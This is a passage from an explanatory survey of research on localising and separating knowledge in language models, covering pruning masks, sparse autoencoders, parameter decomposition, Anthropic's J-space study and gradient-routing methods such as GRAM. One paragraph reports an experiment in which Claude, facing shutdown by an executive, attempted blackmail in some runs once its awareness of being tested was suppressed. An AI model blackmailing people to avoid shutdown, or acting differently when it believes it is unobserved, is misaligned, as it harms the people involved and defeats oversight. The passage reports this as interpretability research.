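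TaxiGPT shows that inconsistent answers like GPT-4's have more than one possible cause. The model may lack a coherent representation of the seating, or it may have one but fail to maintain it as it processes the text. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lepori and others in which language models formed a representation from their prompt but sometimes failed to use it. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to read the seating from the model's activations just before a wrong answer, correct it, and see whether the answer changes.

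## Can knowledge be separated from a model that is already trained?

Researchers could distinguish TaxiGPT's map, position tracker and compass, but all three stayed inside the network. Others have tried to divide trained models into parts they can study or delete one at a time. Their methods differ mainly in what they treat as a part, which may be a set of weights, a few dimensions of the activations, a learned feature or a piece of a weight matrix. Some can suppress a chosen group of facts with little other damage. So far, none seems to have produced a part of a language model that holds some knowledge and still works without the rest of the model.

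### Masks over weights

A mask marks each weight in a network as one to keep or delete. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) used masks to look for small sets of weights in GPT-2 that the model needs for a particular group of facts and for little else. Each group contained 11 to 40 simple facts, such as "A house is a building".

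There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the researchers trained one. They kept the values of the weights fixed, gave each weight a score between 0 and 1, and deleted those scoring above 0.5. Training then adjusted the scores to reduce four penalties. The first was high if the remaining model still preferred some answers to others on questions about the target facts. The second and third were high if its predictions changed for other facts or for ordinary text. The fourth increased with the number of deleted weights. The search covered only the upper half of the layers.

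The table gives averages for seven groups of facts in the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The first row shows the intact model's perplexity, and the other rows show how much it changed.

| Deleted from the upper layers | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| 1.4% of weights, chosen by the mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4% of weights, chosen at random | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
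| Whole neurons (4.7%), chosen by the mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Whole neurons (4.7%), chosen at random | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Deleting the chosen weights more than quadrupled the model's perplexity on the target facts and changed almost nothing else. Deleting whole neurons also suppressed the target facts, but it damaged other facts more than deleting random neurons did. Superposition would explain this. Deleting individual weights gave similar results in larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

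They also tested 20 rewordings. For three groups of facts, perplexity rose by between 492 and 917, which was only around 15% to 30% because the intact model's perplexity on these rewordings was already about 3,200. The rise for the original wording was more than 300%. The mask seems to have suppressed the sentences used in training much more thoroughly than the facts they express.

The chosen weights weren't unique either. When the researchers repeated the search from a different random start, typically only 3 to 4% of the weights in the old and new sets combined appeared in both. Deleting three such sets together raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single set, so each search had missed some of the knowledge. Deleting only the weights that all three sets shared raised it by 8. Wang and Veitch similarly found, with attention heads, that many places in a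 model can produce the same effect.

Some of the lost knowledge also comes back with training. In one test, the researchers deleted the weights for facts behind 363 questions from a commonsense quiz, then trained the model on other questions from the quiz. Its accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 points below the intact model's when they trained only the output layer, and 3.6 points below when they trained all the weights.

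Knowledge-critical subnetworks can be removed, at least for the original wording, but there is no evidence that they can run on their own. The main experiments test only the model that remains after these weights are removed.

### Skills that aren't in one place

Removing everything except one skill is harder than removing a few facts. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud et al., 2025) studied how to turn a large general model into a small specialised one by pruning, which means deleting components the specialised model doesn't need. It found that skills often don't correspond exactly to any set of components that could be kept or deleted.

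Pruning may still be possible despite this, because training can first move a skill to particular components. Michaud and colleagues investigated adding a term to the training objective that aligns a wanted skill with particular components while the model unlearns unwanted ones. For example, a wanted skill and an unwanted one might both depend equally on neurons 1 and 2, so that deleting either neuron damages both skills. But if researchers keep training the model on the wanted skill and penalise it for using neuron 2, that skill may come to depend on neuron 1 alone, and they can then delete neuron 2.

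In this example, the wanted skill was not confined to neuron 1 until the extra training. So if a model still works after this kind of pruning, we know that the skill can be separated, but not where it was originally.

Training a small model on the narrow skill from the start would avoid the problem, but it may not work. On an artificial task, Michaud and colleagues found that a network sometimes had to train on a broad range of data to learn a narrow skill. This happened when skills built on one another, because learning the easier skills in the broad data made the harder one much faster to learn.

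### Subspaces

Masks can only keep or delete a network's existing components, such as individual neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a method for finding a variable that may be spread over many neurons. The researcher hypothesizes that the network uses some intermediate variable to solve a task, then searches for a few dimensions of the activations that act like this variable.

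The method runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. It rotates both activation vectors, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

h′ = Rᵀ[P R h(source) + (I − P) R h(base)]

Here R is the rotation, P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I is the identity matrix. The network then continues from h′. If the k coordinates hold the variable, the output should match what the hypothesis predicts for the base input when the variable is set to its value from the source input. The method adjusts R by gradient descent to make the output match this prediction as often as possible.

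To see why the rotation helps, suppose two neurons store variable A along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and variable B along (−0.8, 0.6). Both variables are 1 for the base input and −1 for the source input, and the aim is to change A without changing B.

| Copied from the source | Activations afterwards | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.24 | 0.68 |
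| Neuron 2 | (−0.2, −1.4) | −1.24 | −0.68 |
| First coordinate after rotation | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |

Copying neuron 1 doesn't change the sign of either variable, and copying neuron 2 reverses both signs. A researcher who tested only individual neurons would conclude that A and B can't be separated, even though a rotation separates them perfectly.

In another 2023 study, Wu and colleagues applied an extended version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price lies between two limits. The activations fitted a hypothesis with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit.

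This is stronger evidence of causal localisation than a probe can give, because the researchers had to predict how the answer would change. But they had to think of the variables in advance, and a trained rotation can find directions that control the answer without normally helping to produce it. Like TaxiGPT's compass, the subspace holds only a current value, so it can't run on its own.

### Features

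Sparse autoencoders don't need a hypothesis. They turn an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuild x from the list:

z = f(Ax + b), rebuilt x = Dz + c

Each row of A detects a feature, f keeps only the strongest responses, and each column of D is the direction that the feature adds.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores mean that an autoencoder has found the network's real features. The first test used artificial vectors in 100 dimensions, each made by adding together about 20 features from a known list of 3,200. Some features were used much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder trained on these vectors explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth recovered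 43%.

Real language models come with no list of right answers, so the paper compared ordinary autoencoders with ones that were restricted during training. One version kept the directions in D at random values throughout training, and another did the same for the detectors in A. The mildest version let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting value was at least 0.8. The table gives the main comparisons for Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 features.

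| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Handicapped autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, one language model describes a feature based on the texts that activate it most, and another uses that description to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature. The probing score measures how accurately a single feature predicts a property of a text, such as its topic. The editing test transfers feature values from one subject to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

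However, the close matches come mostly from the mildest handicap. With fully random directions or detectors, the share of variance explained fell to about 0.6, and editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.63. The mild handicap also still allows a lot of learning. A direction can turn by 37 degrees and keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the standard tests, not as proof that trained autoencoders find nothing real.

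Transcoders are closely related to autoencoders, but they imitate a step of the computation. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a sparse list of features, so researchers can run the network with the transcoder in place of the layer. This makes it more useful than an autoencoder for tracing how one feature leads to another. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders, so their numbers may not apply to them.

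Researchers can interpret features and remove them from activations one at a time, but a feature is only a detector and a direction, so it cannot run on its own. A whole transcoder can run in place of one layer, but it is a new network trained to copy that layer rather than a part taken out of the original model.

### Pieces of weight matrices

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues proposed the first version in 2025, aiming to describe what the network does on any one input with as few and as simple pieces as possible. Apollo Research, where the work began, gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights used to retrieve this fact could form one piece, even if they are spread across many neurons in several layers.

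A second version in 2025 made the method cheaper, and the latest, called VPD, is the first that its developers have applied to a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used it on a small transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the direction v is in the input and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. ROME's edit to a single fact also has this form. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

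A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each token. Deleting any combination of the pieces it rates as unimportant, fully or partly, should not change the model's output. The requirement covers every combination because pieces can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting one changes the score by 5. A test that always deleted them together would miss that both are important. VPD trains the pieces partly on random combinations of deletions and partly on the most harmful combinations it can find.

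The result was about 10,000 pieces in use. An average of 205 of them (2.1%) mattered at any one token. Many have a recognisable role. Those in attention layers typically span several heads, so the head may be the wrong unit for locating some kinds of knowledge. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues manually changed the pieces involved in predicting emotions. Goodfire, which developed VPD, presents this as a way to edit a model's behaviour without training.

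The unimportant pieces are not completely dispensable, though. Deleting random amounts of them raised the network's prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.84. But when the researchers searched for the most harmful combination to delete, the damage grew with the length of the search. The divergence between the damaged network's predictions and the original's, which is zero when the two are identical, was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack, but this result is far from the ideal in which any unimportant piece can be deleted.

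It is also unclear whether VPD works on bigger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested it on one weight matrix from each of three models, along with a transcoder and the paper's own method, ASPD. ASPD ties each piece of the matrix to one feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output, while VPD trains them on the output of the whole network.

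For each test, they chose a feature, found the pieces with the strongest effect on it, and deleted them from the weights. They divided the change in that feature by the change in other features, then compared this ratio with the ratio for randomly chosen pieces. A score of 1 means the edit was no better targeted than a random one.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
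| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Before the comparison with random pieces, ASPD's score for Qwen was only 0.053, so most of the change still fell on other features. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, and Korznikov and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt how well such features match the model's own. VPD's poor scores come from researchers with a competing method, who tested it in a setting it wasn't designed for. Still, the table suggests that finding useful pieces in a small network with VPD doesn't guarantee finding equally useful ones in a large model.

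Cao and colleagues have decomposed only one complete model, GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 pieces. They used this decomposition to examine a well-known circuit that completes sentences with the right person's name. When they removed one pair of pieces from an attention head, the head attended much less to the repeated name, as earlier work on the circuit had led them to expect. Pieces like these are readable and to some extent removable, but they are so small that it would take many to make up what most people would call a piece of knowledge.

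### The J-space: a separation by function

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic separated a model's activations by what the model can do with them. They looked for the concepts that a model could put into words, even if it never does. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They start from the question of how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, where the model chooses a word. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, and they average it:

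J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

Here h_layer is the residual stream at some layer and token position, and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns h_final into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

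Averaging across prompts removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose that moving along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every prompt, while moving along another raises it by 6 in half the prompts and lowers it by 6 in the rest. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first direction counts.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together may cover the whole space of activations, which would leave nothing to separate them from. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be made by adding positive amounts of a small number of token directions, usually no more than 25. Similarly, the three arrows in the superposition example together cover the whole plane, but the points that need only one arrow form three thin lines running out from the centre. At each layer, the part of the activations in the J-space accounts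 for less than 10% of their variance.

This small part strongly influences the model's answers. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

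To check that the J-space was responsible, the researchers ran a comparison on 90 prompts of this kind. They estimated a direction for each hidden concept without using the J-space, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, although it made up only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the much larger outside part worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

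### What survives without the J-space

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space in general. They removed the ten most active token directions at every token and across a range of layers, except directions for words the model was about to say.

The model still wrote fluently. Even with the J-space suppressed over the widest range of layers, it did about as well as before at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, classifying sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Its scores on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that had nothing suppressed. Suppression hurt its performance on mathematics problems much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it didn't have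 to hold the intermediate results in its activations.

The evidence is mixed on whether the J-space holds reasoning and the rest of the network holds knowledge. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. But scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test in which the model has to produce the answer itself, also fell below Haiku's. TriviaQA may differ from multiple-choice questions in how the model has to use a fact, not in whether it has the fact.

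An experiment with a Spanish passage supports this reading. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence was inserted. This suggests that information about the passage's language was also available outside the J-space for some purposes, while answers to direct questions depended on the copy inside it.

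Researchers can also remove one piece of information from the J-space. In one test scenario, Claude worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Normally, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180. The effect lasts only as long as the intervention, because the weights that let the model recognise a test are unchanged.

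Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of their method. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense to a human reader. It finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, either because there is nothing of the kind there or because the method can't detect it. They also have no reliable way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and don't know what causes a concept to enter it. For these reasons, they don't think watching the J-space would be enough to detect every harmful plan.

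The study borrows its main idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared channel that all these processes can use. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, call the study a landmark in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They find many parallels with the human workspace but also point out differences.

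Their theory predicts that the brain has special neurons for the workspace, with long connections to distant regions. The J-space, by contrast, is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so there is no separate part that a researcher could cut out of the weights.

Dehaene and Naccache also think 25 active concepts is too high for the J-space's real capacity, since many of the tokens describe the same thing. In a test with lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at once across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. Another difference is that loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers.

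Dehaene and Naccache proposed further tests, and one has given preliminary results. In it, the model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as one that starts with "violin" and ends with "river". Suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with the Anthropic team before publication, and the team ran some of the study's experiments in response to their questions, so their commentary isn't entirely independent.

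### Extracting a model that runs

The most direct way to get a standalone model is to build one from the network's answers. A finite-state machine is a simple program with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next after each symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted such machines from recurrent networks, which predate transformers, in 2018, and Adriaensen and Maene did the same with small transformers in 2024.

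The procedure tests the network on many sequences and treats two of them as the same state if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same result. Suppose that a network accepts only sequences with an even number of a's. It accepts the empty sequence and rejects "a", so these must be different states. It accepts "aa", and adding any continuation to "aa" gives the same result as adding it to the empty sequence, so these two are the same state. The result is a machine that has two states, switches between them at every "a", and runs without the network.

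These experiments use artificial languages that a finite-state machine can describe exactly, and there seems to be no comparable result for a body of facts in a general language model. One obstacle is the number of states, since a machine describing even TaxiGPT would need at least one for every intersection.

A machine built from a network's answers also copies the network's behaviour as a whole, so it can't be used to separate one capacity from another. The same is true of the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from TaxiGPT's routes.

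A test of VPD comes closest to running a part taken from inside a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their small transformer with only the pieces that the importance network had selected at each token, about 2% of those in use. The prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, so perplexity rose from about 15 to 19. The original network had been that accurate after 12% of its training. The text from the sparse version was still mostly similar to the original's. But the selection changes from one token to the next, and making it requires the importance network as well as all 10,000 pieces. The method runs the whole model sparsely and doesn't yield a fixed part that a researcher could take away and use for one subject.

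## Can a model be trained so that its knowledge comes apart?

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's knowledge of one subject apart from its knowledge of another, which is part of why the two are hard to separate afterwards. Some researchers therefore intervene earlier, either by choosing before training which weights will hold a subject or by restricting the whole network so that each part connects to only a few others. In experiments on language models with up to 5 billion parameters, the first approach has produced knowledge that people can switch off.

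### Choosing which weights learn

Training computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change to that weight would affect the prediction error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these updates depending on the data. For example, text labeled "virology" may update only a chosen group of weights, which the researchers can later delete.

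Suppose that a network has two weights, c in its core and m in a removable module, and that its prediction for some virology fact is c + m. The right value is 1, so the error is e = 1 − (c + m). Each training step makes the updates

c → c + 0.5ke and m → m + 0.5e

where the mask k is 1 in ordinary training and 0 when the text has the virology label.

| Training so far | c | m | Prediction | Prediction after deleting m |
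|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ordinary step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three masked steps | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Three masked steps, then one unlabelled step | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.06 |

Ordinary training splits the fact between the two weights, so deleting m removes only half of it. Masking puts all of it in m. In the last row, the masked network then trains on an unlabelled text containing the same fact. That text updates both weights, but m already predicts most of the answer, so c has little error left to learn from.

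Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It depends on module m being active when the network processes unlabelled text. If m were switched off, the error would be 1 again and c would learn the whole fact. They think this is why DEMix, an earlier method that uses only one module at a time, failed in their tests when some labels were missing.

"Gradient Routing" reports signs of absorption in a 303-million-parameter language model. Whenever the next token was "California", the researchers let the gradient flow through only one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that dimension was also closely aligned with the output vectors for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had never routed there. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, they routed stories about forests and trees to extra neurons and then deleted those neurons. When only some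 of these stories were labelled, deleting the neurons removed more of the model's knowledge of the topic than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. However, it also made the model worse at other stories.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking, a version that does less damage to the rest of the model. The original method blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations, which also changed the updates to earlier layers. The new version computes all the gradients normally, then sets some of the weight updates to zero. It reserves some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted topic and treats three kinds of text differently.

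| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row teaches the network to manage without the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero after training.

In the first experiment, the unwanted topic was Spanish. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the other weights. With 20% unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish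 about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Data filtering, which leaves labelled text out of training, would have a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest in this comparison was still tiny.

To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues turned off the masks in a trained model and measured the gradients from new text, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mainly affected the reserved weights, and English text the others. But the other weights received updates of fairly similar size from both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they didn't measure it.

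The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and articles classed under other topics could still contain some biology. At any given level of performance on general topics, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than models trained without the biology articles, even when the filter also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking reduced general performance by as much as a 5 or 6% cut in training compute would.

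The model was also poor at biology before the deletion, predicting biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 15% of the compute. Letting biology articles update some of the shared weights improved these predictions considerably, and deletion still removed much of the knowledge. Strict separation apparently makes the model learn the subject less well.

### GRAM: one module per subject

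Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They want developers to be able to give a vetted laboratory a model that knows virology, and everyone else the same model without it. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons for each subject to every MLP layer. The layer then computes

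output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The text always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (with probability 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments). General text always updates the core. On 20% or 50% of general batches, training also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without modules. A good deal of virology training reached the core in these experiments, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, simplifies this by describing the core as frozen while the model learns from virology text.

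To measure what a model knows about a subject, Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve to its prediction error at each training step s:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

They then find the step at which the ordinary model had the same error as the tested model, and divide it by the step that corresponds to the ordinary model's final error. If the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and had the same error on virology after 60,000, the ratio is 0.6. This doesn't mean the tested model has 60% of the knowledge. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were negligible, an error only 7% higher would halve the ratio.

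The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The main comparison was data filtering, which trains a separate model for each combination of topics. Another was LoRA, which trains a model on the general data, freezes it and adds a small trainable correction for each topic. The original layer multiplies by a matrix W, and the corrected one multiplies by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. A third, MaxEnt, starts with a model trained on everything and trains it further to make its predictions about the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

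| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results are almost the same as those of filtering, and it needs one training run instead of five. Its ratio for a removed topic was 0.77, and models that had never seen the topic scored 0.78. Both ratios are high because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes knowledge of English and of children's stories. In one example, a boy wakes to a whirring sound outside. The model continued the story with a small alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

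The probability of updating the core controls how complete the separation is. At a probability of 0, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept topics. At 1, these rose to 0.89 and 1.04. The core evidently learns things from text about one topic that are useful elsewhere, so preventing this makes the whole model a little worse.

### Larger models and missing labels

The second test used 800-million-parameter models and more realistic data. It consisted of 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had a tenth as many neurons as the core. GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering on all the measures.

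GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules on, although the model had never trained in that configuration. Four GRAM modules therefore give 2⁴ = 16 usable versions of one model. LoRA, by contrast, got worse on every subject when its four corrections were added together. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better than LoRA's corrections.

Roland and colleagues then compared models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology kept and the other three subjects removed. GRAM and LoRA performed close to filtering at every size, and with all three methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the ordinary model as size increased. A likely reason is that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language from any text, while a larger one also learns what is specific to nuclear physics, which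 general text can't supply. But they note that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. They ran the two largest sizes only once. They also changed how they combined gradients for GRAM at 5 billion parameters, which made its virology result higher than intended.

In the last test, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM used and updated the core and every module on that text. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other two methods. For general text, it was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with the others. Absorption would explain GRAM's advantage on removed subjects, but the researchers haven't tested this directly. They also removed the labels at random. A real classifier would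 be more likely to miss unusual or disguised texts, which may also be the ones that the module is worst at absorbing.

All these results measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out tasks. Nobody knows yet whether the separation would remain after the training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether the trends continue in much larger models. Some subjects may also overlap too much with general knowledge to separate. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

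### Removal or suppression?

A model that does badly on virology may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it in its weights but no longer use it. Researchers distinguish the two by training the model a little more on the subject. If the knowledge is still there, a few examples should restore the model's performance.

However, any language model can learn some virology from virology papers, so retraining should produce some improvement even after complete removal. The retrained model should therefore be compared with one that never saw the subject. In the test with children's stories, retraining on 128 passages per topic raised the ratio for removed topics by 0.09 for both GRAM and the filtered models. The same retraining brought the MaxEnt model almost back to the ordinary model's level, so MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

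Shilov and colleagues counted how many retraining steps their Wikipedia models needed to again predict biology as well as an ordinary model.

| How biology was removed | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Further training after the model was finished (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
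| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model was also slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its recovery. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared it with less-trained models that had not seen the biology articles and were equally good at general text. In the later stages, its recovery matched theirs. It was still much slower than recovery after RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject.

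The answer also depends on how much data researchers use for retraining. Roland and colleagues retrained their 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that someone with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. Slow recovery is therefore evidence that the model contained nothing a particular amount of retraining could build on, but it can't rule out that some trace of the knowledge remains.

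### Separating six million articles

A module per subject is practical for four subjects, or perhaps twenty, but not for every document in the training data. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia so that they could switch off any one of its roughly six million articles. Each MLP layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. A random number generator, seeded with the article's title, picks 100 neurons from the pool, and the model uses these whenever it trains on that article.

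The shared neurons receive updates from every article, and many of these updates interfere with one another. An article's own 100 neurons receive far fewer competing updates, so they learn the facts unique to that article first and leave little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons through repeated updates. This happens without anyone labeling which facts are unique to an article.

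To switch off an article, Ghosal and colleagues used the neurons of the most similar other article instead. The model then mostly lost facts that had appeared only in the switched-off article, and kept those that other articles also contained. A model trained from scratch without that article gave similar results. Both models could still work out some facts that had appeared only in that article, using related facts.

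Articles share these neurons. Each neuron in the pool serves 100/8,000 of the articles, or about 75,000, and two articles have on average 1.25 neurons in common per layer. The combination of neurons identifies an article. A researcher who studied the neurons one at a time would find each involved with a huge, random assortment of subjects, even though the designers know exactly where every article's knowledge is supposed to be.

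### Fewer connections

Limiting the number of connections in a network can also make it easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Because each neuron has so few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

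They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same prediction error. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

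To check each circuit, Gao and colleagues fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation, and the model could still do the task. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. The first test comes closer to running a part on its own than tests that feed the rest of the network a corrupted prompt, because a fixed average contains no information about the current input. But each circuit only chooses between two possible next tokens, which is far less than a body of knowledge.

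One circuit also led to a prediction about when the model would make mistakes. To tell how deeply nested a list is, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), extends the approach from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can each be explained, which isn't true of ordinary models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. They doubt that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones.

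### A separate world model

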